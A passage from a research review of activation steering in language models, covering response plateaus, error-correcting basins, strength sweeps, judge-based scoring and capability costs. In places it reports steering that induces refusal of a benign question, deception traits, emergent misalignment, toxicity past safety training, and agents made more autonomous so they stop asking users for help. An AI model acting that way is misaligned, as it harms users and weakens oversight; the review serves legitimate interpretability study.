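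Plateaus also appear in a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm, GPT-2's form of normalisation. Normalisation alone can make log-odds level off under a strong edit, but it doesn't seem necessary for plateaus. However, this model was first trained with LayerNorm, which was removed during later fine-tuning.

A toy calculation shows how layers that are each almost linear can produce a jump. Put prompt A at 0 and prompt B at 1, and suppose that every layer moves a point from position x to

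x − 0.2 · x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)

which is a slight pull towards the nearer end. No layer moves any point by more than 2% of the distance between the prompts.

| Starting position | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 layer | 9% | 18% | 28% | 39% | 50% | 61% | 72% |
| After 10 layers | 2% | 5% | 12% | 26% | 50% | 74% | 88% |
| After 20 layers | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 98% |

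After one layer, the positions still form almost a straight line. After 20 layers, most of the change happens between 40% and 60%, with a plateau on either side.

### Do concept directions leave a plateau sooner?

Plateaus may occur because models have to suppress interference between concepts. When a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, each active concept also slightly activates others. To compute with these concepts, the model must suppress this interference while still responding to real signals. If so, it should respond more readily to a push along one concept's direction than to an equally large push along a mixture of two.

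Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated an activation at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this movement passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they found the largest movement each direction could cause on its own and set the threshold at half of the smaller one. They took the median response over 30 short pieces of web text.

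They then rotated towards mixtures of the two directions. Let x and y be the parts of the push along each direction, as fractions of the push that breaks the plateau along that direction alone. The researchers fitted the boundary of the plateau with

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p is 2, the boundary is a circle, and only the total size of the push matters. If p is larger, the boundary bulges outwards between the two directions, so a push that mixes them must go further to reach it than a push along either one. The table shows how much further an equal mixture must go.

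| Exponent p | 2 | 2.3 | 3 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part along each direction | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Total push | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.41 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the median exponent was 2.30 for difference-of-means directions, which covered topics such as gender, wealth and various languages. It was 2.19 for SAE directions, 2.16 for directions an algorithm found by searching for large downstream effects, and about 2 for three kinds of control. The strictest control subtracted the activations of randomly paired texts, so it matched the concept directions in everything except a shared meaning.

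The result for difference-of-means directions also held in five other models. It held when the researchers edited later layers, added the vector instead of rotating, or measured the change in output probabilities, with median exponents between 2.11 and 2.50. As they turned the directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily to 2. This is fairly convincing evidence that models respond differently to concept directions than to arbitrary ones.

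The difference is small, however. At an exponent of 2.3, an equal mixture has to go only about 5% further than a pure direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true exponent is higher, because their directions only approximate the model's own. In a toy network with known concepts, they measured exponents of 3 to 3.4, which dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they tilted the directions to a cosine of about 0.8 with the true ones. But they give little weight to the exact values from such a simple network. In early trials, they also found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like concepts, so a high exponent isn't enough to identify a concept.

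If the later layers responded exactly linearly, the downstream movement would be ‖Jδ‖, and the edits that reach any given threshold would form an ellipse. If the two directions also had unrelated downstream effects, the exponent p would be exactly 2, which is why 2 is the natural baseline. An exponent consistently above 2 therefore suggests that the edits have left the range in which the first-order approximation is accurate.

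There are other possible explanations besides error correction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention that training might make models robust to perturbations. Later layers might also push activations back towards the activation manifold, in which case the important directions could vary across activation space. We can't tell from the exponent which of these explanations is right.

### Basins around natural activations

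Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied what surrounds the plateaus. They drew a circle of activations, all of the same length, through an activation from real text. They passed every point on the circle through a few layers and measured how far apart neighbouring points ended up. They call a part of the circle a basin if the layers squeeze neighbours together relative to the rest of the circle, and a barrier if the layers pull them apart.

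The circles replaced straight lines because, in early trials with lines, very long activations passed through the layers almost unchanged apart from a constant shift. This agrees with Taimeskhanov and colleagues' argument that later layers can add only a limited response to a very strong edit.

In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, activations from real text lay in basins, and a barrier usually separated the basins of two unrelated activations. Two artificial activations generally shared a basin, even with the same average and spread as real ones. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen real pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair 94% to 99.6% of the time.

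Real activations usually grow moderately in length as they pass through a layer, while artificial ones in this region often shrank, then began to grow at the normal rate after several more layers. Finlayson and colleagues take this as further evidence that the model moves unusual activations back towards ordinary ones, which would help explain why steered models so often keep writing fluently. But an activation can become ordinary again without regaining its original meaning, so this kind of error correction can preserve fluent text without undoing an edit.

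### Steering from one basin to another

If basins separate different behaviours, steering should work by moving activations across a barrier. Finlayson and colleagues looked for this in Llama 3 8B Instruct, using the difference-of-means vector for refusal. They mapped the region around each token in two answers, one to "Why is the sky blue?" and one to a request for help with poisoning someone. Many of the maps showed two basins along the refusal direction, with the helpful answer's tokens in one and the refusal's tokens in the other.

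They then asked about the sky again, but moved the first token of the answer into the refusal basin. The model refused, and its later tokens mostly fell in the refusal basin without further edits. One strong edit at one token had the same effect as the usual weaker edit at every token. This result rests on very few examples, and it doesn't show that the barrier caused the refusal. The model may have kept refusing only because it had already written the opening of a refusal.

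Languages provide a larger test, since the script of the next token shows which language the model is using. The vectors were differences between average activations on English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia articles at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. Each language had its own basin, and the English basin was the largest. As the researchers moved an activation from the English basin to the Chinese one, the most likely next token changed from English to Chinese.

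This suggests choosing the steering strength separately for each token, because a fixed strength will sometimes stop short of the Chinese basin and sometimes overshoot it. The adaptive method searches along the steering direction and picks the strength, up to a maximum, that reaches the bottom of the next basin. If the token already seems to be in the Chinese basin, the method does not steer it.

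The researchers compared this with the untuned difference of averages, a single strength tuned on 1,000 English Wikipedia tokens, and an "oracle" that tried many strengths on each test token and kept the one with the fewest non-Chinese results. The table shows how often the most likely next token was Chinese, over 10,000 tokens from each source. The web text comes from outside the tuning data.

| Steering strength | Untuned | Tuned | Adaptive | Oracle |
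|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 59.2% | 68.1% | 69.1% | 79.1% |
| Other web text | 58.6% | 74.8% | 77.9% | 82.4% |

The adaptive method beat the tuned strength on both sources, and the differences were statistically significant. On web text, it closed about 40% of the gap between the tuned strength and the oracle. On Wikipedia, it closed only 9%. It also reduced the share of non-Chinese tokens on web text from 8.2% to 6.6%. (The shares don't add up to 100% because some tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.)

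Finlayson and colleagues conclude that basins play an active part in how the model computes. The comparison supports this only modestly, because the adaptive method differs from the tuned one both in adjusting the strength for each token and in using basins to do so. A method that adjusted the strength on simpler grounds, such as how far the activation already lay along the Chinese direction, might have gained as much. The test also measures only the next token's script, so it can't show whether the model would then write sensible Chinese. A comparison with the many other methods that adapt the strength to the prompt would show how much the basins add.

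### Can both sets of results be right?

A plateau is consistent with local linearity, because a nearly flat response can still be linear. In the toy calculation, the slope at prompt A after 20 layers is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. For a point that starts 10% of the way to prompt B, this slope predicts a final position of 0.12%, and the true value is 0.17%. For a point that starts at 60%, it predicts 0.7%, but the true value is 91%. The linear approximation works near A but fails beyond the boundary, even though every layer is nearly linear throughout.

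The size of the edit therefore explains much of the apparent conflict, and the evidence for this is reasonably good. Zhao and colleagues found that linearity weakened with larger shifts, and Nettasinghe and Joseph got their near-perfect fits from tiny ones. None of these studies measured both effects with one vector in one model, from the smallest edits up to the jump.

A small linear model fits larger models better, yet larger models also have steeper jumps between prompts. Perturbation size could reconcile these trends if the first concerns the slope close to an ordinary activation and the second concerns the steepest slope on the way to another one. Larger models could then have simpler plateaus with sharper edges. This is a conjecture, since the first trend comes from GPT-2 models and the second from OLMo and Qwen2.

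The number of layers between the edit and the measurement has the most direct support. In GPT-2 Large, plateaus sharpen as this number grows. Janiak and colleagues found a smoother curve in Qwen2 1.5B when they edited after the seventh layer instead of the first, but they still saw a clear jump. Plateau experiments usually edit the first few layers, while steering usually edits the middle ones, with perhaps half as many layers left. Steering should therefore produce less sharp plateaus than these experiments suggest. The control method of Skifstad and colleagues predicts only one layer ahead before measuring again, so it avoids most of the problem.

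Perturbing along a meaningful direction shortens the plateau but does not remove it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the two concept directions in their main example, wealth and gender, had larger effects than random directions at every angle, on at least 63% of texts. Random perturbations may therefore make a model look less responsive than it would be under steering. But plateaus also appear on the path from one real prompt to another, and along the refusal and language vectors.

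Another possibility is that the log-odds between two answers behave differently from the distance between outputs. Distance adds up changes in thousands of entries, most of which may have nothing to do with those two answers. But when Janiak and colleagues tracked the difference in logits between the two prompts' most likely next words, it jumped in much the same way as the distance. This is weak evidence, from only three pairs of prompts in one small model, but it counts against the idea that plateaus are just a product of measuring distance.

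Plateaus don't by themselves explain why measured log-odds rise in a straight line over part of the range. If a prompt starts in the middle of a plateau, its log-odds should barely change at first, then rise steeply, then level off. Xu and colleagues describe three regions, but none of them is a slow start. Averaging over prompts could hide it, because if the log-odds jump at a different strength on each prompt, their average can still rise in a straight line. Bigelow and colleagues averaged over many prompts, and Tan and colleagues found that straight lines often fitted single questions badly, but this doesn't show that the individual curves contain jumps.

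Another possible explanation is where the unedited model starts. Many steering tests offer two plausible answers, so the model may already be close to a boundary before any edit. In the last row of the toy table, a point that starts at 50% responds strongly to the first push and then levels off, which is roughly the shape Xu and colleagues measured. If this conjecture is right, curves should start straight and then bend on prompts where the model is undecided, but start flat, even in log-odds, on prompts where it strongly favours one answer. Sorting single-prompt curves by their log-odds at strength zero would test this.

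## Sweeps over generated text: where the behaviour peaks and coherence fails

Response curves for log-odds and activations show where a model's response stops being linear, but not whether the model still writes useful text. To test this, researchers raise the steering strength in steps, have the model write answers, and grade them for the target behaviour and coherence. In most sweeps, the behaviour strengthens, peaks and then fades, while the text becomes less coherent.

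A judge can recognise most behaviours only in text that makes sense, so the score depends both on how often an answer is readable and on how often a readable answer shows the behaviour. The score can therefore peak and then fall even if the vector's effect hasn't reversed. The table uses made-up numbers.

| Steering strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are readable | 100% | 95% | 80% | 40% | 10% |
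| Readable answers that show the behaviour | 10% | 40% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| All answers that show the behaviour | 10% | 38% | 64% | 38% | 10% |

The edit works better on the readable answers as strength increases, but the last row falls after strength 2 because fewer answers are readable. Competition between tokens is a separate cause, and it can make a single word's probability peak even in fluent text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues mostly found curves that kept rising because their judge accepted nonsense about the concept.

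### How judges score a steered answer

The judge is usually another language model. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for separate scores from 0 to 100 for the target trait, coherence and relevance to the question. Instead of using the number the judge wrote, they averaged the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. For example, 60% on "80" and 40% on "70" gives a score of 76. They treated the score as missing if the judge refused or put less than 25% of its probability on numbers.

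Missing scores can make strong edits look better than they are if they come mostly from broken answers. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) describes a similar problem with edits that make a model reason for longer. It measures typical length only over answers that didn't fail, and warns that failures become more common under these edits and can be especially long.

AxBench's judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 3 divided by the sum of 1/score, or zero if any score is zero. An ordinary answer that ignores the concept (0, 2 and 2) therefore scores zero, and so does gibberish about the concept (2, 0 and 0). A sweep from no steering to gibberish starts and ends at zero, so the score has to peak in between if steering works at all, and only the height and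 position of that peak are informative.

Coherence can also mean different things. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) defines it as fluency, structure and grammar, then picks the setting that gives the strongest trait while keeping at least 90% of the baseline's coherence. An answer can pass that test while ignoring the question. For example, in *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, Durmus et al. (2024) steered Claude 3 Sonnet with a feature for awareness of gender bias and asked it to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". At strength 5, the model completed it with "she" and commented on the pronoun choice. At strength 12, it wrote mostly fluent sentences about women in elementary teaching but never completed the sentence.

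*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) makes comparisons between methods fairer by matching them on coherence rather than raw strength. For each method, it uses a binary search to find the strength that produces a chosen coherence score, then compares how much of the trait each method produces at that strength. The search assumes that coherence falls steadily as strength increases.

### Fifty behaviours in one model

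Bas and Novak ran the broadest of these sweeps. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours in five groups: recognisable characters such as pirates and vegan advocates, personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, formatting habits, and public figures such as Marie Curie. They computed each difference-of-means vector from five prompts that encouraged the behaviour and five that encouraged its opposite or neutral behaviour, combined with 20 questions. They tested steering strengths from 1 to 20.

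In every group, the average trait score rose at small strengths, peaked at what Bas and Novak call low to moderate values, and then declined. They plot the peaks but don't give numbers for them. Coherence and relevance fell sharply throughout the range and approached zero at the largest strengths. These averages support the assumption behind the search in *Steer Like the LLM*, though individual prompts may not follow the same pattern.

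A minority of traits, mostly formatting or style, did better with stronger steering, probably because a judge can still see double spacing in meaningless text but needs sensible sentences to recognise conscientiousness. Steering worked well for double spacing, but not for all formatting. Writing in capital letters often came out worse than with an ordinary prompt.

It's less clear which groups are easiest to steer, because two parts of the paper rank them differently. In the sweep, characters and formatting had the highest peaks, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and declined earlier. In a separate comparison with prompting, steering scored 90.8 for personality traits but only 67.1 for characters. Public figures steered badly in both analyses, and in the comparison they scored 51.4 with steering against 89.1 with prompting on the same model. Bas and Novak suggest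 that a vector can change a model's disposition but can't supply facts about a person's life.

In that comparison, steering also produced lower-quality answers than prompting, with average relevance of 44.0 against around 80 and coherence of 49.3 against about 88. Steering raised the hallucination score by more than 60 points over prompting, but that gain is impressive only if the judge can distinguish a confident falsehood from a degraded answer. Bas and Novak acknowledge that their judge may give higher scores to exaggerated, caricature-like answers.

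Bas and Novak also tested whether behaviours steer better when the positive and negative training examples are further apart. Across the 50 behaviours, this separation had a correlation of −0.045 with the average trait score, which is indistinguishable from zero. The result seems to contradict the multiple-choice experiments by Braun and colleagues, in which greater separation went with larger effects, but Braun and colleagues measured separation relative to the spread within each class. Bas and Novak describe their measure in one place as a difference between average activations and in another as a difference between trait scores, and neither version accounts for spread. With only 50 behaviours, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.2. The finding is good evidence against using raw separation to choose vectors, but weak evidence against using separation relative to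 spread.

More training data appeared to extend the usable range. For the vegan character, vectors from larger datasets kept improving past the strengths at which vectors from small datasets peaked. Bas and Novak attribute this to larger datasets producing less noisy vectors. Part of the effect may only reflect the units of strength, because they also found that the raw difference between positive and negative examples shrank as the dataset grew, which would make each unit a smaller edit.

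### Three curve shapes in an agent

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) studied a larger model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, acting as an agent. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters are active for each token. The model worked on 50 tasks in which it could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help. For each of five traits, Yap trained a linear probe on SAE features to predict the trait, then used the SAE's decoder to turn the probe's weights into a steering vector.

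Yap counted tool calls instead of using a judge. In the table, an "action" is any tool call except a request to the user. The measure of breakdown is the share of tasks with no tool calls. These figures are for edits at every token, and a dash marks strengths with no result.

| Steering strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy vector: actions per task | 0.30 | 0.88 | 2.10 | 1.92 | 0 |
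| Autonomy vector: tasks with no tool calls | 38% | 22% | 30% | 36% | 100% |
| Tool-use vector: actions per task | 0.30 | 0.72 | 1.48 | 4.00 | – |
| Tool-use vector: tasks with no tool calls | 38% | 52% | 58% | 26% | – |
| Deference vector: actions per task | 0.30 | 0.44 | 1.22 | 0 | – |
| Deference vector: tasks with no tool calls | 38% | 58% | 46% | 100% | – |

Yap describes three patterns as steering strength increases. Autonomy and deference rise smoothly and then collapse. Tool use goes through a "phase transition", in which moderate strengths make the agent worse and a higher strength produces a new kind of behaviour, where web searches make up 88% of its tool calls. The vectors for persistence and risk-taking only suppress behaviour, so the agent stops asking for help but doesn't do anything else instead.

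The rise and collapse under the autonomy vector is clear, though we can't tell where between 3 and 5 the collapse begins. The phase transition is much less certain. Actions per task rise at every step, and only the share of tasks with no tool calls worsens before it improves. Intermediate values of that share are a poor measure of breakdown, because an agent can answer sensibly without using a tool, and the share was already 38% without steering. Three strengths are also too few to distinguish a sudden transition from a steep but smooth rise.

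Failures can count as successes in the suppression curves, because Yap scores a task as autonomous if the agent never asks the user for help, even if it produces nothing usable. By this measure, the persistence and risk vectors, which are suppressive, increased autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations at strength 2, compared with 0.94 for the autonomy vector itself. Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly affect one disposition, to act or to ask. The increase in real actions under the other three vectors supports this, but the scoring rule probably accounts for much of the measured increase under the two suppressive vectors.

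The effect also depended on which tokens Yap edited. Editing only the prompt changed the agent's autonomy, while editing only the tokens it generated had almost no effect. But at strength 3, editing only the prompt left 72% of tasks without a tool call, compared with 36% when Yap edited every token, so editing fewer tokens does not always disrupt the agent less.

### Direction or size?

Yap concludes from a comparison of two vectors that coherence depends on an edit's direction as well as its size. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't support it. At strength 3, text stays coherent with the autonomy vector and collapses with the deference vector. However, the deference vector has a length of 28.54 and the autonomy vector 10.58, so the edits at that strength have lengths of about 86 and 32. We'd expect the larger edit to do more damage even if only size mattered. The vectors also act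 at different layers, 15 for deference and 22 for autonomy.

Other results in the same study are better evidence that the length of an edit alone doesn't determine whether the agent breaks down. At strength 3, the tool-use vector adds an edit of length 72 at layer 21, and the agent still calls tools in 74% of tasks. The autonomy vector at strength 5 adds a smaller edit, of length 53 at layer 22, but the agent stops calling tools entirely. The two layers are adjacent, so their activations should have similar lengths.

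The risk vector is an even closer comparison because it acts at the same layer as the tool-use vector, comes from the same SAE and is almost as long (22.45 against 23.84). The probes also predicted the two traits equally well. But the tool-use vector greatly increased the number of actions, while the risk vector did not raise it above the baseline at any strength. The obvious difference is direction, since the two vectors are nearly at right angles.

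The size of an edit also matters, since every vector does more damage when it is long enough. Each direction plausibly has its own limit on how large an edit can be before the model breaks down. However, this evidence comes from one model and a rough measure of breakdown.

### A narrow range for the Eiffel Tower

In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to reproduce Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration with an open model. Louapre found a single SAE feature for the Eiffel Tower at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, rescaled its direction to length one, and swept the strength from 0 to about 15. At each strength, the model answered 50 general instructions, and a judge scored the answers using the AxBench method.

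Below strength 5, the model behaved almost normally and never mentioned the tower. Between 5 and 10, mentions became more common, while fluency and instruction-following dropped abruptly. At higher strengths, the concept score fell again as the output turned into strings such as "E E E E". The harmonic mean peaked at strength 8.5, about half the typical length of an activation at that layer.

Even the best setting performed poorly on 400 further instructions. The model averaged 1.03 out of 2 for the concept, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of the three scores averaged 0.44, compared with 1.67 when Louapre told the model to mention the Eiffel Tower. Any answer with at least one point on all three measures has a harmonic mean of 1 or more, so at least 56% of the answers scored zero on at least one measure, which the separate averages don't show.

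One reason is that different prompts need different strengths. The prompt "Who are you?" produced a claim to be a large metal structure at strength 8 and gibberish at 11. When the prompt asked for business ideas, the edit had no obvious effect at 8, but at 11 the answer clearly mentioned the tower.

The point of breakdown depends on the generation settings as well as the edit. Louapre made sampling less random and penalised repeated tokens, which together made the text more fluent without weakening the concept. Clamping the feature instead of adding to it increased mentions of the Eiffel Tower without further harm to fluency. Steering two or eight Eiffel Tower features at once helped only slightly.

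Anthropic used much higher settings in its demonstration, between 5 and 10 times the feature's highest activation in the training data. The equivalent for the Eiffel Tower feature would be about 25 to 50, but Louapre got gibberish almost every time above 20. The reason for the difference is unknown. Claude 3 Sonnet is probably a much larger model than Louapre's, but Anthropic has not published the layer it used or all the details of its method.

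### Anthropic's earlier sweep

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported a range that seems wider. It tested 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet, at nine steering strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, stayed close to normal between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and dropped sharply outside that range. Results on PubMedQA, a test of medical questions, were similar.

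Within the range, steering clearly changed multiple-choice answers. For example, an anti-abortion feature increased the selection of anti-abortion answers by 50%. Some effects were unintended. The feature for awareness of gender bias raised measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%.

Anthropic uses "sweet spot" for the range of strengths in which the model isn't badly damaged, which includes strength 0, while Louapre uses it for the range in which the concept appears and the text is still acceptable. Louapre's range therefore starts only once the edit has a visible effect. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions can hold up after free writing has started to deteriorate, because picking an answer requires much less text than writing a paragraph.

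Anthropic found it surprising that all 29 features shared a range, which seems to conflict with the large differences between Yap's vectors. But the nine test strengths were several units apart, so a feature that started to fail at 6 could look the same as one that started to fail at 9. All the features also came from one SAE in one model.

### Fluent summaries with invented facts

Summaries can be checked against their source text, which can reveal damage that fluency scores miss. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability as the models summarised conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They built difference-of-means vectors from 100 pairs of examples and used strengths from −5 to 5.

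Most of their scores came from automatic measures, which they checked by having GPT-5 mini rate 250 summaries at each strength from 0 to 1. This check appears to have used the readability vector, since the simplicity scores changed.

| Steering strength | −5 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity of language | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
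| Fluency | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Faithfulness to the source | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

At positive strengths, the simplicity score rises slightly and then falls as the text breaks down. At negative strengths, which should make the language more complex, the score keeps falling. The text is equally broken at −5 and 5, but the judge seems to rate broken text as hard to read, which counts as success when steering towards complexity and failure when steering towards simplicity. Whether a sweep shows a peak can therefore depend on the direction of steering.

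Almost all of the useful effect comes at a strength of 1 or less, where fluency and faithfulness are close to normal. Raising the strength from 1 to 1.5 increases simplicity by 0.02 and lowers fluency by 0.24.

Braun and colleagues describe two stages of decline in the summaries. The model first invents facts that fit the target, and at greater strengths it repeats words associated with the vector. In one case, an unsteered 1-billion-parameter model summarised an article about the airline Finnair, which faced criticism for its statements about flying over Ukraine. When steered towards positive sentiment at strength 1.5, the model wrote that people had praised Finnair for reassuring passengers. The text reads fairly well, so a judge given only the summary could count it as a success. Invented facts were much more common with sentiment than with readability, which may be why faithfulness holds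 up better than fluency in the table.

The usable range also depended on the target. Topic scores rose up to strength 2 and fell at 5, but toxicity hardly appeared below 2, by which point the text had already deteriorated badly. Braun and colleagues attribute the lack of toxicity at lower strengths to safety training. The vector alone may have no usable range for toxicity, but adding a prompt that asked for toxic language produced it at moderate strengths without a complete breakdown of the text. Larger models generally stayed coherent and faithful at strengths that badly damaged smaller ones.

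### What steering costs on other tasks

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured how much a model's reasoning worsens when it also has to be, for example, humorous or empathetic. They tested Goodfire's Auto Steer, a tool that takes a request in plain language, chooses SAE features and sets their values. Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters reasoned through 171 MMLU questions under 14 requests. GPT-4o-mini broke each request into weighted criteria, then rated each answer from 1 to 5 for coherence and for the requested behaviour.

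| | No request | Request in the prompt | Auto Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: behaviour | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 8B: coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 8B: accuracy | 64% | 66% | 46% |
| 70B: behaviour | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| 70B: coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 70B: accuracy | 86% | 87% | 73% |

Steering produced more of the behaviour than prompting but lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points in the smaller model and about 13 in the larger one. The drop varied widely between requests. The 8-billion-parameter model answered 61% of questions correctly with "concise" but only 25% with "educational", which is the rate expected from guessing among four options.

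Sprejer and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it lacks the required answer tag, so the losses include both faulty reasoning and failures to finish in the right format. More importantly, they tested only the tool's default strength, which may be past the point where the behaviour peaks. A lower strength might keep much of the behaviour with smaller losses, and the larger model may seem more robust only because the default is milder for it.

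Other studies found much less damage. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), MMLU accuracy fell by only 1 to 3 percentage points as strength increased, and was highest at strengths from 0 to 2. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* also reports that steering largely preserved MMLU accuracy in 11 models. But it took the answers directly from the models' logits, so the models didn't generate any text. Small risks per token add up over a long text, so an edit can barely affect single-token answers and still ruin a chain of reasoning. This could explain much of the gap between these results and those of Sprejer and colleagues, although the vectors and strengths also differ.

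It would not explain all such losses. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) steered Phi-3 Mini towards refusing harmful requests and found worse performance on tests of factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a test question, so excessive refusal can't have been the reason. *Steering Under Compression* measures capability at each strength on about 200 maths problems that the model has to solve in writing, with single-pass MMLU only as a secondary check. The written problems are a better test for anyone who wants to use the model's written answers.

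### The same number can be mild or ruinous

In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge to make two models less sycophantic. Every vector had length one, and they applied each edit at a middle layer to all tokens. Using a separate set of questions, they chose the strength whose effect on the log-odds of the sycophantic answer differed most from that of random vectors. For all three critical roles, this strength was 2,000 in Gemma 2 27B and 200 in Qwen 3 32B.

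At a strength of 500, some edits made Qwen repeat phrases such as "the truth that is the truth". At 2,000, one random vector made it answer all 16 factual questions with nothing but repetition. In Gemma, random vectors at 2,000 barely changed the log-odds, and the model still gave a readable reply to a philosophical argument under the Skeptic vector. A strength that leaves one model's output readable can therefore make another model of similar size produce only repetition.

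The factor is exactly ten partly because of the strengths tested. Kelkar and colleagues tried 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 in Gemma, and one tenth of each value in Qwen, because Qwen's activations are shorter. The best strengths on a finer grid might differ by a factor of 6 or 15. Louapre's 8.5 also multiplies a vector of length one, so the setting for Gemma is more than 200 times as high. These numbers are far from interchangeable, even allowing for the studies' different goals and measures.

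### Ranges side by side

The table lists the strengths from these studies. "Raw vector" means the strength multiplies a vector that keeps its original length. The table includes only coherence figures from *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). All 313 answers passed the paper's coherence threshold at strength 1, but only 63 did at strength 3 and 4 at strength 5.

| Study and model | Vector | Unit of strength | Peak of the behaviour | Onset of breakdown |
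|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bas and Novak, Llama 3.1 8B | Difference of means | Raw vector | Low to moderate, within 1–20 | Gradual from the start |
| Yap, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B | Autonomy probe via SAE | Raw vector, length 10.6 | 2–3 | Between 3 and 5 |
| Yap, same model | Deference probe via SAE | Raw vector, length 28.5 | 2 | Between 2 and 3 |
| Louapre, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | One SAE feature | Vector of length 1 | About 8.5 | About 7–9 |
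| Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet | 29 SAE features | Anthropic's steering factor | Not measured | Beyond ±5 (test accuracy) |
| Braun and colleagues, 13 models | Difference of means | Raw vector | 2 for topic | 1–1.5 in the judged sample |
| *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Qwen3.5-27B | Difference of means at layers 0–15 | Raw vector | Not compared | Between 1 and 3 |
| Kelkar and colleagues, Gemma 2 27B | Role vectors | Vector of length 1 | 2,000 (log-odds) | Not reported |
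| Kelkar and colleagues, Qwen 3 32B | Role vectors | Vector of length 1 | 200 (log-odds) | By 500 for some roles |

Several raw difference-of-means vectors fail at strengths somewhere between 1 and 3, but this range doesn't hold for every model. *FineSteer* (2026) found that a Llama 3 model kept improving as strength rose from 1.5 to 4.0, and that the best value varied significantly between models. The same strength can also mean very different amounts of editing. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* adds vectors at 16 layers, whereas Bas and Novak use one, and its text fails correspondingly early.

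Dividing each edit's length by the activation's length would remove some of these differences, but most of the studies don't report the lengths needed. Louapre's best edit was about half as long as the activation. Yap describes the tool-use edit at strength 3 as 12.8 times the "RMS norm" of the residual stream. If this is the root mean square of the activation's 2,048 entries, the edit was about 28% as long as the activation. The autonomy edit that broke the same model was then only about 21% as long, assuming activations in the next layer have a similar length. On these assumptions, Louapre's best edit was more than twice as long, relative to the activation, as the edit that broke Yap's model, though the two studies used different vectors and models.

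Even for one model and vector, the highest usable strength depends on the prompt, the sampling settings, the length of the answer and the judge's definition of coherence. Finding it therefore requires a sweep under the conditions in which people will use the model, with enough prompts to measure both the edit's failure rate and its average performance.

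## Rotations, curved paths and adaptive strength: can the range be extended?

A strong enough edit ruins a model's text. A common explanation is that the edit pushes activations off the activation manifold, where later layers can't decode them properly. The validity-decay model of Xu and colleagues starts from this assumption. If the assumption is right, an edit that moves towards the same concept but stays near the manifold should work at greater strengths than straight-line addition. Researchers have tried rotations, curved paths and strengths that vary by token. These edits often achieve a similar effect with less damage to the text, but there is little evidence that they achieve a much stronger effect before the text breaks down.

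A new method can appear to have a wider range only because its strength setting has a smaller effect at the same value. A fair test therefore compares the coherence of methods when their effects are equal, or their effects when coherence is equal.

### Angle and length

Adding a steering vector to an activation usually turns the activation towards the vector and makes it longer. If the vector and the activation are equally long and at right angles, the activation turns by 45° and grows by 41%. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* separates these two changes in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It uses one dataset for truthfulness, one for toxicity and two for sentiment.

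The researchers first trained linear probes to recognise each concept from whole activations, from activations rescaled to length one, and from length alone. Probes on whole activations were 58% to 93% accurate, and rescaling changed their accuracy by less than 1 percentage point in every case. Probes that used only the length were 45% to 58% accurate, which is close to guessing.

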